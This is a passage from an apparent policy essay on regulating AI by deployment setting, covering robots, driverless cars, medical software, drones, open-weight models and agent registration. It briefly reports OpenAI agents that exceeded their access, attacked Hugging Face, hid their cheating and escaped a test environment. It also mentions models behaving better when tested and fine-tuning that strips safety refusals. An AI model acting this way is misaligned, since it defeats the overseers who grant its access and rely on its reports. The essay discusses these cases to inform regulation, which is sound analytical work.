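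There is some evidence that robots need such minimums. Eide and Holt cite a 2025 Google DeepMind study in which every leading model tested broke a robot's physical safety limits at least 30% of the time, though newer models may do better. They suggest that this failure rate should be below 15% before a robot begins provisional work near care-home residents. That would still be high for a robot whose only protection was the model's judgment.

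An AI's permissions may also need to shrink even when the AI has not changed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose tests assumed a normal market. In a severe disruption, those tests no longer show that the agent is safe, so the authorization system would lower its trading limits, require a person's approval, or let it only make recommendations. Shajari tested the method with a simulated broker. The test shows that the software can enforce such rules in one setting, but not that it would prevent losses in a real crash.

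### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Some American lawmakers want to ban the most capable AI in every setting. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

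*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), was broader. It also included systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

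The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems. The EU uses the same compute threshold, but crossing it only adds duties for the developer. Aguirre suggests registering training runs above 10²⁵ operations but would not prohibit any below 10²⁷, a threshold a hundred times higher.

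The bill's list of "precursor" traits may matter more than its definition of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill lists six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them, including for internal use. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

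Reason objects that the bill would ban AI that people already use. The sponsors themselves said in September that current models could hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. There is other evidence that AI already automates some of this research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's estimate that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's contribution to research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

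The criticism of the bill's reach therefore seems correct, at least for frontier models, though the sponsors may well intend that reach, since they cited the abilities of current models as a reason to act. Reason's complaint that the bill punishes what a system could do, instead of harm it has done, applies to every maximum rule and to much ordinary safety law. A better objection is that the bill sets no measured thresholds for the traits. A programming assistant that saves each AI researcher an hour a day accelerates research, but a company could not tell from the quoted words whether the assistant does so "greatly". The company's managers could go to prison if they recklessly misjudged this.

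The bill also sets one capability limit for all surfaces (*c*<sub>max</sub> in the notation of the first section), and a system above it is illegal even in storage. A model that can speed up AI research would be illegal in an offline toy as well as in a laboratory. This is consistent with the sponsors' fear that such a system could escape any restrictions, but it means the bill does little to regulate drones, insulin pumps and other machines that can kill people with much weaker AI.

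In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) thinks that a temporary pause may be necessary and that the United States certainly needs an AI agency, but he opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. A ban in one country would not bind developers elsewhere, so the bill would also make international agreements a goal of American policy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft text for a treaty that might postpone superintelligence for decades.

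Other proposals are narrower. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that superintelligence is close, argues that a fully closed loop of this kind is a more important and practical target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. Even inspectors who disagree about how capable each model is could check whether people still make decisions between one model and the next. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would instead require developers to give information to a federal evaluation programme before deployment, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025).

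### Decisions closed to every AI

A government can also bar all AI from a role, however capable or reliable it is. The clearest example is the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US Defense Department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. Both are political commitments, and neither provides for inspectors to check the software.

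A flat ban suits this decision because nobody can collect good evidence that an AI would make it reliably. Engineers can test a drone for thousands of hours, but there are no comparable records of real nuclear attacks for an AI to learn from. Warning systems have also made serious mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Another officer might have believed the report, so human control does not guarantee a good decision, but it gives people a chance to notice a machine's error before anyone acts.

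In November 2026 the United States and China discussed a wider limit. After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

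Rules like these need no capability grade, but they have to specify what human involvement means. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved, and so is one who can question the evidence for an hour. An AI that just analyses warning data can heavily influence a launch decision if the president has only a few minutes to respond. Keeping AI away from the launch controls is therefore not enough. The 2022 American commitment is better on this point because it covers actions that inform the decision as well as those that carry it out.

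### Limiting the design instead of the capability

If autonomy is a design decision, as Feng and colleagues argue, regulators could limit an AI's autonomy and tools regardless of its capability. This has practical advantages. An inspector can quickly read a list of an agent's tools, whereas, according to Cotra, METR's staff spent months investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Design limits also apply to weak systems in dangerous jobs. They would let a hospital use the best available model to advise its nurses without giving it control of a pump.

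But some dangers require almost no autonomy and no tools. Removing a chatbot's internet access would not make its advice on pathogens safe, so a regulator also has to consider what information the model contains and whether its safeguards can keep users from getting it.

A capable system can also go beyond the access its developer gave it, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents took part, that they tried to hide their cheating, and that they acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. A rule based only on the tools OpenAI had granted would have classified these agents as isolated. Users can often add tools that the developer left out, and Aguirre's definition of autonomy addresses this related problem by including systems that people could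 easily make autonomous.

How much this matters depends on how the limit is enforced. Even a brilliant hacker running a pump's dosing program cannot exceed a maximum dose built into separate hardware that no software can change. The independent mechanism that brings down a C6 drone offers similar protection. But software enforces network barriers and account permissions, and software has flaws. Suppose that, with identical tools and instructions, a weak agent gets past such a barrier once in a million tasks and a strong one once in a thousand. A company running 10,000 tasks a day should then expect about one escape every 100 days from the weak agent and ten a day from the strong one.

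A regulator could therefore start with limits on autonomy and tools, then test for the particular skills that might let an agent get around them, such as finding software flaws or persuading a supervisor. General intelligence would matter much less. Feng and colleagues' certificates could suit this approach because each one lists both the model and its tools. The issuer could allow the weak agent to order supplies through three approved websites and refuse the strong one the same permission until the company had a barrier that could contain it.

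## Widening a permission, and keeping it valid after the model changes

A certificate that names one model, its tools and its setting describes the system as it was when tested. Developers soon want to use the system more widely, and some replace its software every few weeks. Regulators of automated driving have dealt with both problems for several years.

### Starting on a few roads

An automated driving system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours its maker designed it for. A regulator can approve a small domain first and enlarge it later.

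When UN Regulation 157 began in January 2021, it let drivers look away from the road while the car kept its lane at up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. In practice, this meant motorway traffic jams. In June 2022 the UN's vehicle forum raised the limit to 130 km/h and added automatic lane changes, with effect from January 2023.

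Automated driving is harder at higher speeds. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop. In that time it covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, and it has 4.7 times the kinetic energy at the higher speed. Mercedes-Benz had started selling its system in Germany only that May, so the forum can't have relied on much road experience when it raised the limit. It relied mainly on stricter technical requirements. Germany's vehicle authority moved more slowly, approving the Mercedes system for 60 km/h in 2021 and for 95 km/h in December 2024.

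In June 2026 the forum approved broader rules for cars that do all the driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that such a car must drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system and must keep monitoring the cars after sale. According to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management systems and a safety case than on pass/fail tests. The size of the permitted domain will therefore depend largely on the strength of the manufacturer's safety case.

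The rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that it will treat the version for countries in its 1958 vehicle agreement as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Under that agreement, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. One lenient authority could therefore let a car into many markets. The United States, Canada and China backed identical rules under a separate agreement, which does not make members recognize each other's approvals.

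### California's steps to driverless service

California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, and it rewrote its rules in April 2026. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles, or 500,000 miles for heavy trucks. It must also prepare a safety case covering the hardware, software and operations.

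The regulations themselves, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, require the manufacturer to certify that its cars are incapable of driving themselves outside the approved domain. A company that already has a deployment permit needs fresh approval before its cars can:

- operate at a different level of automation;
- use a new type of road or a new area;
- drive more than 15 miles per hour faster than before;
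- drive in conditions that the permit excluded, or on different days or at different hours.

A new vehicle model also needs approval. For an ordinary car, each of these changes requires an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles. Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in five days. The paperwork would probably take longer, since the DMV has 30 business days to decide whether an application is complete and another 30 to ask for corrections.

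The DMV also stopped asking companies to report every time a test driver switched the automation off, even as a precaution. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, so the department now asks about failures that stop the system from driving reliably. A company could also have improved its numbers under the old measure by telling its test drivers to intervene less.

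### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had passed through all of California's stages by 2023. That August the state's Public Utilities Commission, which separately regulates passenger services, let it charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

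On 2 October a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The Cruise car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car dragged her about 6 metres as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, which put it back at the first step.

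The DMV's two main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said that Cruise had not told officials about the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise replied that it had played them the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to show the video without explaining it, but a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

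The suspension worked quickly because Cruise owned the cars and could call them in. It also shows that a staged permission depends on honest reporting, since officials who cannot trust a company's account of one crash have little reason to trust its reports on a million miles of driving.

The 2026 rules give the DMV more options short of suspending a permit. It can reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or require it to put drivers back in the cars. It can still suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information or its cars pose an imminent hazard. The company can then request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but its cars stay off the road in the meantime. Police can report traffic violations by driverless cars, and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that manufacturers must respond within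 72 hours.

### How much a clean record proves

If a system fails at random at a constant rate *λ* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without failing is *e*<sup>−*λn*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *λn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also applies to failure rates per hour.

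| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free record needed | How long that might take |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 10 robots running nonstop: 12.5 days |
| One per 16,700 miles | 50,000 miles | 50 cars at 100 miles a day: 10 days |
| 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US average | 250 million miles | 8,000 cars at 100 miles a day: about 10 months |
| One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 1,000 aircraft at 3,000 hours a year: 1,000 years |

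California's mileage requirement alone can prove only the second row. The 8,000 cars in the third row roughly equal the combined private robotaxi fleets of China and the United States in 2025, according to figures CTV News cites. But those cars run different companies' software, so a regulator could not pool their records. A single failure also lengthens the task, because it raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7.

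Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by September 2025. By its own analysis, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, and about 80% fewer with any injury. These crashes are common enough for a meaningful comparison, but deaths are much rarer. Even if Waymo's cars had caused no deaths over those miles, the upper limit on their death rate, by the rule of three, would be 2.4 per 100 million miles, twice the average for American drivers.

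The fault that caused Cruise's car to drag the woman was rarer than most crashes. When Cruise recalled its cars, it estimated that a similar accident could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A 50,000-mile test would have had at most a 0.5% chance of exposing the fault. To have a 95% chance, Cruise would have needed to test its cars for between 30 million and 300 million miles.

Eide and Holt's proposed robot scheme has a similar weakness. A care-home robot could move from provisional to "earned" status after 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in total. But even 400 hours with no interventions would only show that the rate is below 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. A robot that needed help that often would still pass about 20% of the time. Eide and Holt describe their thresholds as unvalidated proposals.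 The scheme does have useful protections once a robot has earned its status. The robot keeps that status only while it continues to meet set standards, a near miss automatically suspends the permission, and evidence from a care home does not count towards a permission for a private house.

This kind of testing can't show that catastrophes are rare enough. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues sets a target of less than one event with 1,000 deaths per ten million years, and confirming that would take 30 million years without such an event. The formula also assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones and that failures are random. These assumptions may not hold, because attackers look for the conditions in which a system fails, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

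A regulator therefore needs other evidence for rare disasters, such as hardware limits that work even if the model fails. Near misses can help with more ordinary accidents. The European Commission tested this on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Judged by the distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash would look more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. That distance would not have predicted Cruise's accident, in which the worst mistake came after the collision.

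### Software updates on the road

All of these records belong to a particular version of the software. A company with 3,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would collect 9 million miles in a month. If it released a new version every month and restarted the count each time, even a month without a death would only show that the death rate was below 33 per 100 million miles, which is about 28 times the American average. Regulators have to let some evidence from earlier versions carry over, or nobody could ever prove much about software that changes.

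But an update can leave a fault in place or create one. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times that school year when Waymo's cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus. Five of these came after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem.

In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, a manufacturer needs a certified system for managing updates. The manufacturer must record which software version each car runs and check whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must get the approval extended or apply for a new one. A change to automated braking would probably require this, but a new music app would not. The manufacturer makes this judgment first, and the authority audits its process. In September 2026, a UN working party adopted amendments on software identification and updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs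 (2026).

California's list of changes that need approval covers where, when and how fast a car drives, but not a new driving model. A company could replace the whole model and keep its permit if the cars stayed on the same roads at the same speeds. An earlier draft, preserved in California DMV's *Express Terms* (2025), would have made companies report material changes to the safety case within 10 business days. The final rules omit that duty, although the DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a car has autonomous functions that the company never disclosed. The rules also encourage faster updates in one respect, because a privately owned car may not drive itself until it has the latest validated safety update.

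Newer driving software makes it harder to tell what an update has changed. In older designs, separate programs recognise objects, predict their movements and choose a path, so engineers can replace one and retest mainly that part. Japan told a UN group in October 2026 that some companies now use a single AI model for the entire task. Retraining such a model to recognise school buses could alter how it merges onto a motorway. Japan also warned that investigators may struggle to find out why such a model caused a crash, or to reproduce what it did.

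The same month, the Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and control of changes, so that authorities would not need to reapprove each new model. This would save a lot of time, but a company with good procedures can still release a bad model, and the authority would learn of it only from monitoring.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has a different solution for medical software. In 2022, Congress gave it the power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company may then make the changes in the plan without another submission. For example, a company that sells software for detecting eye disease might want it to work with a second camera. The plan would have three parts.

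1. **The description of modifications** lists each intended change. "Accept images from camera B" is specific enough to test, but "improve accuracy" is not. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so the plan could not add a test for glaucoma.
2. **The modification protocol** explains how the company will make and check each change. It covers where new images come from, how the company retrains the software, which tests the new version must pass, and how the company will release it and inform users.
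3. **The impact assessment** compares the benefits and risks of each change with those of the unmodified device, and considers how the changes might interact. Training on images from camera B might make the software worse with camera A, so the protocol would have to test both.

The FDA reviews the plan before it authorises the device. Later, the company retrains the software and runs the tests. If the new version passes, the company documents the result and releases it. If it fails, the company cannot use the plan to release it.

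The pass mark has to allow for chance. If the protocol requires the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to stay above 85%, a version that found 180 of 200 cases would barely pass, with an interval from about 85% to 93%, and one that found 178 would fail. The company must also not keep testing versions until one passes by chance. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such versions will pass when tested independently.

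These plans can save a lot of time. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) submission within 90 days, not counting days spent waiting for the company, and a plan avoids this review for every change it covers. Similarly, the EU AI Act does not require a new assessment of a high-risk system that continues to learn if the provider planned and documented the changes at the first assessment.

The drawback is that the company must know in advance what it will change. A company that licenses a frontier model cannot describe the model it will use in two years. It could specify tests that any replacement must pass, but the replacement might have new weaknesses that those tests don't cover. UpDoc's approved plan for its insulin app avoids much of this risk by requiring the dosing logic to remain a fixed algorithm whatever else changes.

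### What should trigger a new assessment

A company that uses someone else's model can change its product in several ways, and each change undermines different evidence. The delays in this table are rough estimates for a well-prepared company with automated tests.

| Change | What may no longer be true | Check before use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt or stored instructions | Results on the tasks they affect | Repeat the standard tests automatically | Hours to a day |
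| New tool | The grade of the deployment surface, and what the whole system can do | Regrade the surface and try the tool in isolation | A day if it only reads data; one to two weeks if it can act |
| Fine-tuning (extra training on the company's own data) | Refusals, reliability and dangerous capabilities | Test all three again | One to three weeks |
| New underlying model | Almost everything except limits built into hardware | Full assessment, then a supervised start | One to three months |

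A system should be reassessed when its capabilities grow as well as when its performance falls. If a company replaces a model with a better one, the product will probably still meet any minimum capability rule, but it may break a maximum one. A warehouse agent that becomes good at hacking will still move pallets as well as before. Each trigger for reassessment must therefore include tests for the capabilities that the permission was meant to exclude.

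The amount of compute used in fine-tuning is a poor test of when new obligations should apply. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model in the earlier sections, that is 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸, less than a 600,000th of that threshold. Yet Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, could remove many of its refusals. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also weakened the refusals somewhat.

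Sorting changes by type saves review time. If a company made 20 changes a year and each needed a 30-day review, the reviews would take 600 working days in total. If only two were new models that needed the full 30 days, six were changes to tools or fine-tuning that took five days each, and 12 were prompt changes that took one day each, the total would fall to 102. But the company would then have a reason to describe a new model as a minor update, so the regulator would need records of which version was running. The regulator would also need the model's supplier to announce changes, because a company that uses a model over the internet may not notice when the supplier replaces it.

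Shajari proposes a more precise method, in which the operator records the evidence that supports each permission and the model, tools and conditions that evidence depends on. When something changes, software finds the affected evidence and rechecks only that. The method also covers actions already under way. If an agent queues a trade and the agent's limit falls before the trade goes through, a checkpoint rejects the trade because it carries an outdated version number. But someone has to record all those connections correctly, and a missing one would leave old evidence in force. Some agents also rewrite their own instructions and memory while they work, so the system can change without anyone deciding to change it. A regulator could require a fresh test of these agents after a fixed number of days.

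Urgent repairs need an exception to prior approval. If Cruise had needed approval before correcting its software, a rule meant to protect pedestrians could have kept the dangerous version on the road. A regulator could let a company install such a repair immediately but restrict the cars to fewer roads until testing is complete. For less urgent changes, the company can keep the old model driving, so customers lose no service, while the new one runs alongside it and the company compares their decisions. The comparison cannot show how other drivers would react to the new model, so the company would still have to try it on a few cars first. Eighty cars driving 100 miles a day would cover 56,000 miles in a week, enough to find common faults but not one as rare as Cruise's.

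## Enforcing the limits

Limits on where an AI may work, and on which version may run there, are useful only if someone can tell when a company breaks them. Detecting violations is harder for AI than for most products because different organisations hold the facts an inspector needs.

Suppose a rule bars a model with expert hacking skills from running an internet-connected care-home robot. An inspector can measure the force of the robot's arms before it goes on sale. The care home's network staff can see the robot exchanging data with an outside server, but if the data is encrypted, they can't tell which model is replying. The model's provider knows the model and its hacking ability, but may receive only pictures and text, with no sign that they come from a robot. None of them knows both how capable the model is and where it is deployed, so a rule that depends on both has to make these organisations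 share what they know.

If the model runs on the robot's own computer, the model's provider may not know that the robot exists. An inspector could compare the digital fingerprint of the model file with that of the approved version. A different fingerprint would prove that the file had changed but not how, because compressing a model to fit a cheaper chip changes the fingerprint as completely as training it to ignore its safety instructions does.

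### Six points of control

| Who the rule binds | What they can check | What they can stop | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device maker | Motors, force limits, radios and original software | The sale of a machine without the required limits | Owners' modifications and home-built machines |
| Importer | The maker, model number and certificates | The entry of a whole product line | Machines already in the country, and software that owners download later |
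| Deployer | The machine's location, connections and logs | A link to particular equipment | Models that staff or suppliers add without permission |
| Model provider | The model version, test results and customer accounts | Access for one customer or for all | The customer's actual product, and copies running elsewhere |
| Cloud host | The customer's identity and use of computing power | The computing service | What the model is doing, unless the host reads customers' data |
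| Chip maker | The buyer and, with special features, the chip's location and connections | The use of a chip without a licence | Chips already sold without those features |

Rules for device makers and importers are the cheapest to enforce, because makers and importers are far fewer than owners. A border officer can check a drone's origin much more easily than what its software can do, but a ban based on origin excludes harmless drones along with any dangerous ones. Bode (2026), in *drone ban*, attacks the US ban on Chinese-made drones as protectionism and complains that the government has offered no hard evidence of the security risks it claims. He says many of the banned drones are better and cheaper than their rivals.

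### Remote ID

The United States has tested enforcement on a large scale with drones. Since September 2023 the FAA has generally required drones to carry Remote ID, which broadcasts the aircraft's identity, position, height and speed over radio signals such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Built-in equipment also broadcasts the pilot's position, while an add-on module broadcasts the take-off point. Drones of up to 250 g flown only for fun are exempt.

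A police officer within range can use a drone's Remote ID signal to find the pilot. But the signal contains a serial number instead of a name, so identifying the owner requires the FAA's registration database. *Drones* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that officers had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who typically answered within 48 hours. Most drone flights last less than 35 minutes, so a reply that took 48 hours would arrive long after the drone had landed. All seven police agencies that GAO asked about this process said it would delay their response too much. The state, local and tribal forces it contacted also knew little about Remote ID. GAO's sample was too small to represent American police in general, but the delay affected every force that needed an owner's name.

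The FAA has since fixed part of the problem. GAO records that by January 2026, five years after issuing the Remote ID rule, the FAA had built an interface that lets authorised users look up registrations. In March the FAA showed police how to use an application that displays the data. The Department of Homeland Security had expected to finish its own application by August 2025, but GAO still lists the related recommendation as open. The equivalent for AI would be a registry that links a machine's identity to its model and permissions. The drone experience suggests that building this link could take years longer than writing the rule.

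Compliance has also been incomplete. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) gives FAA figures from April 2025, more than a year after the agency's grace period for operators ended. Only 50% of commercial registrations and 31% of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment. These are shares of registrations, not flights, and some of the registered drones may no longer fly. ASSURE's sensors could detect signals from at most about 10 miles away, and no national network combines such detections.

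Even a drone that identifies itself may be breaking the rules. About 22% of the activity ASSURE recorded was above the usual 400-foot limit, though some of it may have been legal because of nearby buildings. When a VIP visit closed the airspace over part of Indianapolis in July 2024, the sensors detected two drones in the restricted area. The researchers suspected one belonged to the police but couldn't confirm it, because Remote ID does not show whether a flight has permission.

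An informal count by Rupprecht Law, an aviation law practice, suggests that regulators should check manufacturers before owners. In December 2025, the firm examined 7,459 registrations of drones from four makers in one of the FAA's two registries. About 4,600 did not appear to have built-in Remote ID, and only 18 of those listed an add-on module, though some owners may have registered the wrong serial number. Rupprecht Law wants the FAA to refuse certain approvals to a drone model until its maker has declared that the model meets the standard, which could replace thousands of checks on buyers with one check on the model.

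Police also need the time and authority to act on what they detect. New York City's police log about 23,000 illegal drone flights a month, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026). Spending one hour on each would occupy more than 140 full-time officers. In late November 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that most drone-detection methods do not breach wiretap law. But Wilkinson (2026), in *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement*, reports that the opinion did not cover methods of stopping a drone. Police need accreditation and one of the scarce places at an FBI training centre to use those methods.

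### DJI's removal of geofencing

Geofencing can prevent a violation instead of identifying the violator afterwards. Software on the drone compares the drone's position with a map and blocks flight in restricted areas. DJI, the dominant drone maker, introduced this voluntarily in 2013. On 13 January 2025, it began replacing its American no-fly zones with warnings that leave the decision to the pilot.

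DJI argued that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible and had never required geofencing, but had chosen measures such as Remote ID instead. Its maps did not always match the FAA's. A pilot could get instant FAA approval to fly near an airport, then have to wait for DJI staff to unlock the drone, a serious problem for emergency services. DJI also said that a similar change in Europe had produced no evidence of increased risk. Its head of global policy, Adam Welsh, told DroneXL (2025) that geofencing "was never going to stop a bad actor", since people could get around it by, for example, disabling GPS.

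Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, disagreed. He wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted*. ASSURE predicted that removing the blocks would probably lead to more flights into protected airspace, but its study ended before the change, so it could not measure the effect.

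Later sightings don't settle the dispute. Khan (2026), in *America has a drone problem. Can its defenses keep up?*, reports that the FAA recorded 601 sightings near airports from April to June 2026, up from 320 in the previous quarter. Both quarters came after DJI's change, and more people probably fly drones in spring than in winter. Sightings can also be mistaken. In June a JetBlue pilot reported a possible collision, but inspectors found no evidence of one.

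DJI's complaint about delays was a good reason to connect its unlocking system to the FAA's approvals, but a weaker reason to remove the blocks. Welsh was right about determined offenders, but many people break the rules through ignorance or carelessness. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) describes a man whom prosecutors charged with flying a DJI drone in restricted airspace in Houston. He was trying to film a church. A geofence might have stopped him if its map had included the temporary restriction. DJI's argument that Remote ID can replace the blocks is weakest for drones under 250 g, which also lost their blocks and don't need Remote ID for recreational flights.

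AI providers' voluntary limits have the same weakness as the flight limits DJI built into its drones. DJI's limits could cover most of the drones in a country, but no law required them, so the company could remove them through an app update.

### Why open-weight models are the hard case

After release, a provider that hosts its own model can still change the rules, watch for misuse, slow down a suspicious account, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain point out that the provider loses all of these powers over a copy that someone has downloaded. It can delete the original file from its website, but it cannot find or recall the other copies.

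Users can also remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing costs. Developers have since looked for more durable protections. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from models' training data, and the models then resisted extensive attempts to teach it to them. This is promising for specialised knowledge, but it would be much harder to remove hacking skills without also making a model worse at ordinary programming.

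A test of the original model proves little about modified versions. Companies might compress the model, merge it with another, or give it tools and put it in a robot. If testing each version took one specialist two weeks, 1,000 versions would take about 40 working years. Customers can also weaken a hosted model's safeguards, as an experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo showed, but the provider can detect this and close the account.

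Rules about where an AI may be deployed are hard to enforce mainly because a robot can run an open-weight model with no outside connection. The model's provider and the cloud host then cannot monitor its use. That leaves enforcement to the robot's manufacturer and the organisation that uses it, and both may lack the expertise to test a model for dangerous skills.

These models are already widely used by businesses. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor among its examples. The companies like the models because they work well, cost little and are easy to adapt. The chairs call their use a security risk and warn that removing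 the models later would take years. They want to keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to develop American open models as an alternative.

Those restrictions are easier to enforce than a ban on downloads, because they bind contractors and infrastructure operators that the government can identify and audit. But they depend on a model's country of origin, not its capability. They would bar a weak Chinese model from summarising maintenance records, while a highly capable American one could control the equipment. Auditors would also need a record of each model's origins, since a contractor might unknowingly buy a modified Chinese model under another name.

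Restricting open weights also has drawbacks. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company, and outside researchers can examine it more thoroughly than a hosted one. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks. Toh and Jain's ban on publishing the weights of Tier 3 models would protect against future releases in countries that adopted it, but not against models that people have already copied.

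### Registering agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving AI agents identifiers, somewhat like the Remote ID signals that drones broadcast. A website could check an agent's identifier to learn who runs it, and a regulator could link the identifier to the agent's model and permissions. A power company could then refuse any agent without a permit for industrial controls. If an agent caused damage, investigators would know whom to contact.

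Registration would mainly identify agents whose operators follow the rules. An agent can visit a website through an ordinary browser, and the models that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 had no reason to identify themselves. A site could block every visitor without an identifier, but people would then have to prove they were human, and perhaps who they were. That requirement would be reasonable for a power station's control system, but on a health forum it would be a serious loss of privacy.

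A registry could also harm competition if large websites accepted only agents from their business partners. A law could reduce this risk by requiring sites to treat all registered agents alike. Regulators would probably need to register each operator and type of agent instead of every copy, because one company can start thousands of copies in minutes.

### Limits built into hardware

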